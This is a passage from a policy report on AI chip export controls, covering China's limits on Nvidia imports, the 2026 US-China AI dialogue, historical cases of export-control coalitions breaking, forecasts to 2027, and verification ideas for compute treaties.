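Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, defending American policy in November 2026, said China's own chips "are probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The estimates above support him on the quality of China's best chips, but they are less informative about how much computing power China can assemble from worse ones.

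### Beijing's limits on buying from Nvidia

Chinese officials began discouraging companies from buying Nvidia chips soon after Washington loosened its rules. In July 2025 the internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. In September the regulator told large companies to stop buying another chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

China's policy on the H200 was less absolute. In July 2026 American licences covered a growing number of buyers, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). In August the Chinese government began to issue import permits case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent were the first to receive chips. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, American licences were understood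 to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, and most of that allowance had to stay outside mainland China. Several companies reportedly received 10,000 chips in the mainland, a tenth of a full allowance.

This arrangement lets Chinese internet companies train models on Nvidia chips abroad while Huawei keeps most of the market at home. It also explains why so many H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. But the American licensing rule of 16 November makes training abroad harder.

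Bessent attributed the "paucity of orders" for the H200 to China's effort to build its own chips. The applications for 3.4 million chips suggest that demand was stronger than he implied, and Beijing's import limits better explain why few were delivered.

### How substitution weakens the leverage

The strength of a threat to cut off chip supplies depends on how much the target would lose. Suppose China could import 879,000 H200s a year, the number BIS approved, and Huawei made the equivalent of 480,000 H200s. If the United States stopped its sales, China would lose 65 per cent of its new supply. If Huawei doubled its output, China would lose 48 per cent, and if Huawei quadrupled it, 31 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a government might make large concessions for chips in one year and much smaller ones a few years later.

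Proposals such as Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement rely on this threat. Substitution also lowers the security benefit (B in the earlier inequality) for governments already in the coalition. If China could make good immersion lithography machines, Dutch ministers would struggle to justify barring ASML from selling its own there.

The leverage has moved to earlier steps in production. SMIC needs ASML's machines and the engineers who maintain them, and Huawei's chips need memory. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that produced the required light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Getting a working laboratory machine to run reliably in a factory can also take years. The MATCH Act's sponsors are therefore right about where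 the remaining leverage is, whatever one thinks of their methods.

### Did the controls cause the substitution?

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the chip controls "a failure" in May 2025, arguing that they had given Chinese companies the motive and the government support to develop their own products. Nvidia lost sales because of the controls, but his argument does not depend on his motives. Before 2019, Huawei had TSMC make its best chips, and Chinese factories generally preferred American machines to state-funded local ones. American restrictions then made foreign suppliers unreliable, which gave private companies the same reason to buy Chinese that their government had always had.

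The opposite view is that the government would have replaced Nvidia eventually, and that the controls at least made it do so with worse machines. The Big Fund dates from 2014, and *Made in China 2025*, the industrial plan that the State Council published in 2015, aimed for 70 per cent self-sufficiency in core components and materials by 2025. Washington did not cut off the telecoms company ZTE until 2018 or Huawei until 2019. China also built dominant companies in solar panels and batteries without any foreign embargo to push it. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, supported the point about worse machines when he told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money, but the ban on advanced chips.

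The two sides are partly talking about different controls. A ban on finished chips leaves Chinese buyers with only Huawei to buy from, which brings it revenue and engineers who learn its software. This probably speeds up the switch to Chinese chips. A ban on chipmaking machines probably slows the switch by limiting how many chips SMIC can make for Huawei, although it also creates customers for Chinese toolmakers, as Japan's suppliers have found.

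If the controls had been the main cause, Chinese purchases should have recovered once BIS relaxed them by licensing the H20 and then the H200. Instead, Chinese officials limited purchases of both, which counts against Huang's explanation. Beijing may already have decided, because of the controls, never to depend on Nvidia again, and no evidence can rule that out. But the distinction matters little for current policy, because Beijing now decides how many chips enter China.

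### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Chinese and US officials had met to discuss AI once before, in Geneva in 2024, after a commitment by Xi Jinping and Joe Biden. The meeting produced no decisions, deliverables or joint statement, China-US Focus reported at the time. Later that year the two presidents did affirm that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Chinese commerce ministry confirmed that the first session took place in September as part of the eighth round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23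 to 25 September.

The governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed there. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue seventh of eight. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American and Chinese wording. The accounts match closely except for the name of the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text still uses "AI".

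The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it mentions no agreement on this. China's foreign ministry also said Trump had called for cooperation on super intelligence, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The White House does not appear to have published a comparable account. The main American account comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that AI must not carry out major military actions on its own.

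| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed; next exchange "by November 2026" | Agreed; next exchange "in November 2026" | Agenda, and whether the November round took place |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed | Agreed | What counts as an incident, who answers, what follows an alert |
| Humans involved in major military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Xi called for human control of AI in general | Which decisions, and how anyone would check |
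| Limits on chips, data centres or training | None | None | Everything |

As of September, neither government had explained what would justify using the channel (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). This was still true two days before Shenzhen, and nobody had named the channel's staff, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By late November, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin signed in Shenzhen does not mention AI (Xinhua, 2026, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*).

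American officials have also set limits on where the talks may lead. Bessent's modest aims were to exchange good practice for testing models before release and to let each side warn the other of serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). At Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global regulation of AI. So the American government, more than the Chinese one, currently rejects in public the kind of treaty that Belfield proposes.

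### Would Beijing keep a limit on compute?

The Chinese government could certainly enforce a limit on computing power. In 2026 it has restricted the computing power of its richest companies against their wishes, and most of the chips they wanted have stayed out of the country. A few dozen companies and state bodies run the largest data centres, and officials control their land, their electricity and much of their finance. An American president would need Congress, or an ambitious reading of existing law, to do the same.

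But every compute restriction that Beijing is known to have enforced helps Huawei and SMIC. A limit on training, or on the production of Chinese chips, would hurt them and their state shareholders. Medeiros described China's weak policing of nuclear and missile exports by its state firms, which is a poor precedent. The import permits show that officials can enforce a limit, but not that they would enforce one against a national champion.

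Inspection is a larger obstacle. Belfield's proposed registry would require SMIC to report how many Ascend chips it produces. Inspectors who traced the chips could learn which foreign machines made them and where the memory came from. The Commerce Department would want that information to decide which factories and suppliers to blacklist next. Cryptographic monitoring would not solve this, because it can't hide how many chips there are. As long as Washington is trying to hold SMIC back, an honest declaration would put China at a disadvantage.

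China has long refused formal nuclear talks on the ground that its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) explain in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. It could make the same argument about compute, where it trails the United States. A freeze on the number of chips in each country would keep China in second place permanently. A single ceiling on the size of any training run would instead bind American companies first, because they have more computing power. Beijing might find such a ceiling attractive, and Washington would resist it for the same reason.

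Statements by Chinese officials and scholars suggest that their government sees some security benefit in restraint. Xi called for shared rules and technical standards in July 2026. *China US launch AI dialogue*, a newsletter's survey of Chinese opinion, quotes Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urging cooperation on catastrophic risks. A text from Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that either side could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation, and that AI might help small groups make biological weapons. Such scholars influence the debate but do not speak for the government, and they tend to prefer negotiated limits to bans. Another Tsinghua CISS paper calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and recommends that the two sides agree on red lines.

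Several Western writers disagree about whether to offer China chips in return for cooperation on AI safety. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening export controls in exchange for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the same article, thinks that publicly framing Chinese progress as illicit makes technical talks harder. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) would leave export controls out and keep to a modest exchange between technical experts. Keeping the two issues apart will be difficult, because the dialogue began inside the trade talks and Bessent has led both for the Americans. Chinese and American participants in an unofficial dialogue in October 2025 had also agreed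 that the Entity List was an appropriate subject for negotiation, according to a consensus document published by NCUSCR (2026), a New York non-profit.

Mallaby's trade has become more problematic since 2025. Beijing has shown it does not want many H200s, so offering more would win very little in return. It would presumably value Blackwell chips more, and EUV machines most of all. But once SMIC had those machines, Washington would have far less left to withhold if China broke its word.

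Over the next few years, Beijing might therefore keep only promises that don't require it to open SMIC's factories to outsiders. Reporting serious incidents and keeping humans in charge of weapons both meet that condition, and neither would burden Huawei. Outsiders could observe whether anyone answers the incident channel, but they could hardly ever verify who, or what, made a military decision. China would accept an inspected cap on training only if it expected American companies to obey the same cap, and neither Trump nor Kratsios has given it reason to expect that.

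## What the cases share, and where coalitions are likely to break

This table applies the five questions about any promise to each case. The last column shows how the coalition broke or why it has held.

| Case | What the champion stood to lose | One body promotes and polices? | Needs the leader's technology? | Leader keeps the same rule? | Can outsiders see a breach? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
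| Western Europe, gas pipeline, 1982 | Large orders in a recession | Varied | Yes, for turbine rotors | No, it kept selling grain | Yes | Open refusal of a rule the allies had never accepted |
| Japan, Toshiba Machine, 1981–87 | One $17 million order | Yes | Little | Mostly | Hardly | Lax enforcement, then reform |
| Norway, Kongsberg, 1974–87 | The survival of a division | Partly | Little | Mostly | Hardly | Lax enforcement, then reform |
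| Russia, rocket engines, 1993 | About $350 million | Unclear | Little, but it wanted launch contracts | Yes | Yes | Held in part, for a larger reward |
| China, missile and nuclear sales, from 1991 | Little money, but a partner against India | Yes | Some, for reactors | Not after 2008 | Mainly intelligence agencies | Lax enforcement, then an open exception |
| Netherlands, ASML, 2019–26 | Little while sales rose; now about €6.5 billion of yearly sales | Partly | Yes | On machines, but not on AI chips | Machines yes, servicing less | Held; now close to open refusal |
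| South Korea, memory, 2022–26 | Little while memory is scarce | Hardly tested | Yes | Yes, for plants in China | Machines yes, memory less | Held through dependence |
| Japan, toolmakers, 2023–26 | Little | Yes | Partly | On machines | Mostly | Held at low cost |
| United States, Nvidia, 2025–26 | Billions of dollars a year | Yes | Does not apply | It is the leader | Only after Congress published licences | Self-exemption |
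| UAE and Saudi Arabia, 2024–26 | Their chip supply | Yes | Yes | Loosened for China | Hardly | No known breach |
| Malaysia, 2025–26 | Tenants and investment | Yes | Yes | Not for American cloud companies | Hardly | Lax enforcement, now tightening |
| Singapore, 2025–26 | Some trade | No | Partly | Not for American cloud companies | Hardly | Cooperates, but does not enforce American law |
| China, as target | Its chipmakers gain from import limits | Yes | Less each year | Does not apply | Hardly | Substitution |

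### What tracks the outcomes

The outcomes correlate most closely with how much a country stood to lose by complying and how much it depended on the leader's technology. South Korea, Japan since 2023, the Netherlands until this year and the Gulf states had either little to lose by complying or much to lose by cheating. Governments openly quarrelled with Washington in 1982 and 2026, when its rules threatened large sales.

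Dependence did not guarantee compliance, however. Europe's turbine makers needed General Electric's rotors in 1982, but their governments saw no security reason for the ban and told them to deliver anyway. Washington narrowed its penalties within about a week.

The five questions omit an important factor, which is whether the government itself fears the buyer. Japan and Norway did, and both tightened their laws after the propeller sales became public. China's leaders wanted Pakistan to be stronger, and Chinese companies kept helping Pakistan through five rounds of promises. Malaysia has no quarrel with China, so its enforcement will probably last only as long as Washington is watching.

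The visibility of the goods is a better guide to how a government will breach a commitment than to whether it will. Governments openly refused to comply over turbines and reactors, which nobody can hide. Where nobody checked the goods against the paperwork, governments mostly failed to enforce the rules. Better inspection may therefore turn some hidden breaches into open disputes. The open dispute of 1982 was harder to settle than the hidden breach of 1987, but everyone knew what the dispute was about.

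### Three suspected causes

State ownership does not predict breach. Two pairs of companies make the fairest comparison, because in each pair a state-owned firm and a private one faced the same choice. Norway's state-owned Kongsberg and the private Toshiba Machine both gave their licensing offices false descriptions of the same order. In 1982 the state-owned Nuovo Pignone and the private John Brown both defied the American ban. Russia's state exporter gave up part of its sale, while China's exporters often kept selling. Ownership matters more after a breach, because a government that owns the exporter can stop a sale quickly, and other governments are less likely to believe that it didn't know.

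A ministry that both promotes and polices an industry is a better warning sign, though only of poor checking. MITI, the US Commerce Department and Malaysia's trade ministry all had both duties, and all approved or missed doubtful buyers. But Norway had separated ownership of Kongsberg from licensing and still missed the company's sales, while Japan's METI has both duties today without a known failure. The combination is also very common. For example, the Dutch trade minister, whose government licenses ASML's exports, was on a trade mission in the United Arab Emirates before flying to Washington this week, according to IO+.

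The White House may have concluded that the Commerce Department was too close to the trade it regulates. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the bureau's November rule on remote access. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Commerce was then under attack over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, so political embarrassment may explain the change just as well. The Treasury also has competing interests, because it leads the trade talks with China.

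The leader's exemptions tend to come before the followers' refusals. Reagan lifted the grain embargo about 14 months before the Europeans refused the pipeline ban. Washington won India an exemption from nuclear supply rules in 2008, and China promised Pakistan a loan for two reactors in 2010. The Dutch government began to resist openly about a year after the first deal on Nvidia's H20 chips.

But American exemptions are so frequent that almost any allied decision follows one, including decisions to cooperate. Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration after BIS had approved hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips for China. Dutch ministers have not cited those approvals against the MATCH Act. An exemption probably makes a refusal easier to defend at home, but the threatened loss better explains why a government refuses.

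### How much thirteen rows can prove

The table has only 13 rows, while its five yes-or-no questions allow 32 combinations of answers. It can rule out a simple claim, such as "state-owned companies always cheat", but it cannot separate the effect of dependence from that of low cost. The rows are not independent either, since the United States led or pressed for the controls in nearly all of them. Whoever fills in such a table already knows the outcomes, and may write "partly" where "no" would not fit the pattern.

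The choice of cases is a bigger problem, because people know about them mostly through scandals and public disputes. The Toshiba sale came out because a former employee of a trading firm wrote to Paris. Kongsberg had been selling controllers to the Soviet Union for about 13 years before the police tallied the sales. France never admitted the sale of metal-forming presses that caused an American firm to lose its order. By contrast, an official who turns down a licence rarely announces it, and a company that decides not to apply leaves no record. Compliance could be much more common than these cases suggest, and so could undiscovered cheating.

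Breaches are also slow to come to light. The propeller machines reached Leningrad in 1983, and the public learned of them in 1987. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and blacklisted it in November 2026. At that pace, most breaches committed in 2027 would become public only after the forecasts below expire.

### Forecasts to the end of 2027

The probabilities in this table are this report's own judgement. They cover only events that outsiders will be able to observe by 31 December 2027, so a low probability of a public breach does not mean a secret one is unlikely.

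| Weak point | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Older lithography machines | An American rule takes effect that requires ASML to get a licence before servicing immersion machines at some Chinese plants | 50–60% |
| | The Dutch government forbids ASML to obey such a rule | 1–4% |
| Hub countries | American authorities blacklist or charge another company or trader over AI chips that passed through Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia | 85–95% |
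| | Malaysia charges somebody under its 2010 export-control act over AI chips | 20–35% |
| American licences for China | Nvidia resumes licensed sales of data-centre AI chips to China | 30–45% |
| | BIS licenses a Blackwell-class chip for China | 3–8% |
| Memory chips | American or South Korean authorities bring a public case over banned high-bandwidth memory reaching China | 30–45% |
| | The South Korean government publicly refuses an American memory control | 1–4% |
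| Gulf data centres | G42 loses its licence-free access to chips | 15–25% |
| | The Commerce Department penalises G42 or Humain for breaking its conditions | 2–6% |
| US-China limits | The two governments publish a numerical limit on chips, data centres or training compute | 1–2% |
| | Both confirm that their channel for AI incidents has named contacts | 40–55% |

The estimated probability that an ally will openly refuse is very low, because doing so would immediately expose its national champion to punishment. No current ally has openly refused to cooperate on chips.

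The rule on servicing depends first on Congress. Few forecasts of these events have been published, and the closest is in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026). McGuire, who supports chip controls, thought on 5 December that Congress was likely to pass the MATCH Act by the end of the year, but three days later Senator Gallego warned of a delay. On the bill's original timetable, if the law is signed after about 5 May 2027 and the departments use their full extension, the rules might not be issued by the end of that year. The estimate assumes a 65–75 per cent chance that Congress acts in time and an 80 per cent chance that the administration then issues the rules, which gives a combined chance of 52–60 per cent. The administration might stall to avoid provoking Beijing, as it held back other restrictions for that reason in 2026.

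In the hub countries, investigators have years of old sales to work through. Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). McGuire adds that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a new Singapore company. Megaspeed ended that year with $5.7 million in cash and later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips.

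Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. McGuire suspects one of them was Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. American law does not stop companies from selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States, and inspectors in Johor cannot prevent those sales. Another American case is therefore close to certain, but it would be poor evidence that Malaysia's enforcement had got worse. A Malaysian prosecution would be better evidence about Malaysia's enforcement, but it is less likely because officials there have so far acted mainly on names that Washington supplied.

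Nvidia's sales to China depend on Washington continuing to issue licences, Beijing letting the chips in, and Nvidia wanting to sell. If these were independent and each had a 65–75 per cent chance, the chance of all three would be 27–42 per cent. The estimate is slightly higher because a trade deal could bring about all three. Blackwell sales are much less likely. According to McGuire, Congress will probably pass the AI Overwatch Act, which would write the Blackwell restrictions into law for at least 18 months. If it passed this month, the restrictions would last until at least mid-2028.

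High-bandwidth memory stacks are small, valuable and scarce, so they attract smugglers. Some stacks have already reached China from South Korea. BIS's November rule does little about this because, as Morrison Foerster notes, its control on data centres leaves out high-bandwidth memory. Prosecutors would also have to trace parts that a packaging company may already have built into a processor. The South Korean government itself has little reason to refuse a control while its companies can sell all the memory they make to American customers.

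G42's licence-free access expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS accepts that the company has become American or approves a new application. BIS has military and commercial reasons to agree. A public penalty is less likely than a quiet warning, because American companies will use most of the campus. If BIS let the access lapse, that would be good evidence that Washington is willing to use its leverage over a friendly state-owned buyer.

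A limit on compute would need a change of policy in both Washington and Beijing. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that after the September summit, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer confirmed there were "no specific new AI developments" and Trump said he would leave AI regulation unchanged. The incident channel is more likely to succeed because both governments have already agreed to it in writing and it costs their chipmakers nothing.

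### Where the old comparisons mislead

Chips age much faster than most of the goods in the historical cases. The Leningrad machines could cut propellers for many years, and Pakistan could keep its missiles in storage. The American government took eight years to rule on those missiles, enough time for Nvidia to bring out about four generations of AI chips. If a penalty for selling chips took that long, the chips would be obsolete before it was imposed. But rapid ageing also helps the supplier, because the buyer has to keep buying new chips. The leader can then reward compliance in instalments, as the United States did with Russia's launch contracts.

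The quantities are also very different. The Leningrad order was for four large machines and the first missile dispute concerned 34 missiles, but companies asked BIS for permission to sell China 3.4 million AI chips. Counting every chip by hand would be impractical, but with a complete list auditors could check a random sample. Suppose a site should hold 100,000 chips and 1 per cent are missing. An auditor who asks to see 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. The same sample works almost equally well for a million chips. The problem in Malaysia is that there is no such list to sample from.

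Private companies make these chips and earn far more from them than Toshiba Machine earned from its propeller machines. Even after inflation, the yearly sales ASML has at risk are more than a hundred times the value of the Leningrad order. Companies this large can push a government towards breaking its promise, but they can also hold back when their government does not, as Nvidia did in November. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers little guidance on this, because its bargain is between governments.

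Remote use has no real counterpart in the earlier cases, because nobody could rent a propeller machine in another country and use it remotely. A Chinese company can rent chips in Johor without any export taking place. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that cloud companies already log the type of chip, the hours used and the network traffic for billing. Those are better records than Japanese customs had of Toshiba's machines.

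Customers can avoid BIS's November rule by spreading their work among several providers. The rule applies above roughly 760 H100 chips at one data centre or a group of linked ones. A Chinese company could rent 700 at each of ten unconnected sites, 7,000 in total, without any site needing a licence. It would struggle to train one very large model that way, but it could run existing models for many users.

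### What the treaty proposals would fix

Side payments, shared rules, verification and a leader that shares the costs have all helped keep governments to their promises. The treaty proposals are strongest on verification. Belfield proposes a chip registry and random audits, and Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry with checks on buyers. A registry would give Malaysia's trade minister the list of importers he asked Washington for. An auditor who compared Toshiba's application with the machine on the dock would have found that the machine had nine controlled axes, not the two listed.

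Governments could start with these simple measures soon. Ansari rates 20 technical mechanisms for governing compute, and considers using billing records possible today and checking cloud customers' identities possible in the near term. Software that recognises AI training from power and network use has reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests, but only with data centres that were not trying to hide anything.

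The mechanisms that a treaty between rivals would need most are the least ready. One is a meter built into the chip that counts its operations and stops it at a limit. A design that Ansari reviews would take up less than 1 per cent of the transistors on an H100, so space on the chip is not the obstacle, but nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have the meter. If work began now, that point would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. People close to China's EUV project expect working chips from it around 2030, so China might no longer need to accept the meters by the time they were widespread.

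The main benefit Belfield would offer members is access to chips, which they would keep only while they comply. This avoids the mistake Washington made in the 1990s, when it rewarded most Chinese promises in advance. The proposed International AI Agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, and Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint project. These offers would appeal to Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, which want chips. They would do much less for the Netherlands, which the coalition would ask to stop selling chipmaking machines. The State Department's entire proposed $250 million Pax Silica Fund would replace about twelve days of the ASML sales at risk.

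Shared rules would make it harder, at least on paper, for countries to exempt themselves. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, the United States could not sell China large numbers of advanced chips until inspectors had approved China's regulation of AI. The 2024 change to Dutch licensing and Japan's controls suggest that allies accept limits more readily when they administer the limits themselves. A joint agency would build on this, whereas the MATCH Act would let Washington impose its rules on any ally that did not adopt them.

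But neither treaty provides a good remedy if the leader itself leaves or breaks the rules. Brookings notes that the United States depends on European, Japanese and Korean lithography machines, materials and memory, so its allies could in theory retaliate. Brookings advises against using those supplies for leverage, however, and few allied governments would want to risk losing American protection by trying.

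The proposals don't specify who should bear the cost of lost sales. A fixed formula could help. For example, members could contribute to a fund according to how much their own chip companies earn. The largest share would then come from the United States. Congress would have to approve the American contribution, and so far it has been quicker to propose restrictions on allied companies than payments to them.

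Substitution is harder for any treaty clause to address, because refusing chips to outsiders gives them a reason to build their own. A treaty could reduce that incentive by offering a realistic way back to foreign supplies, as Belfield's does, but Beijing's limits on the H200 suggest that this offer is already losing its appeal. A treaty would also do little about a member that wants the target to succeed, as China wanted Pakistan to. Inspectors could expose the help, but exposure did not stop China from building the reactors at Chashma.

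China also has reason to fear that Washington would use inspection data to choose its next blacklist targets. A treaty might forbid members from using such data for export controls, but neither proposal appears to include that rule.
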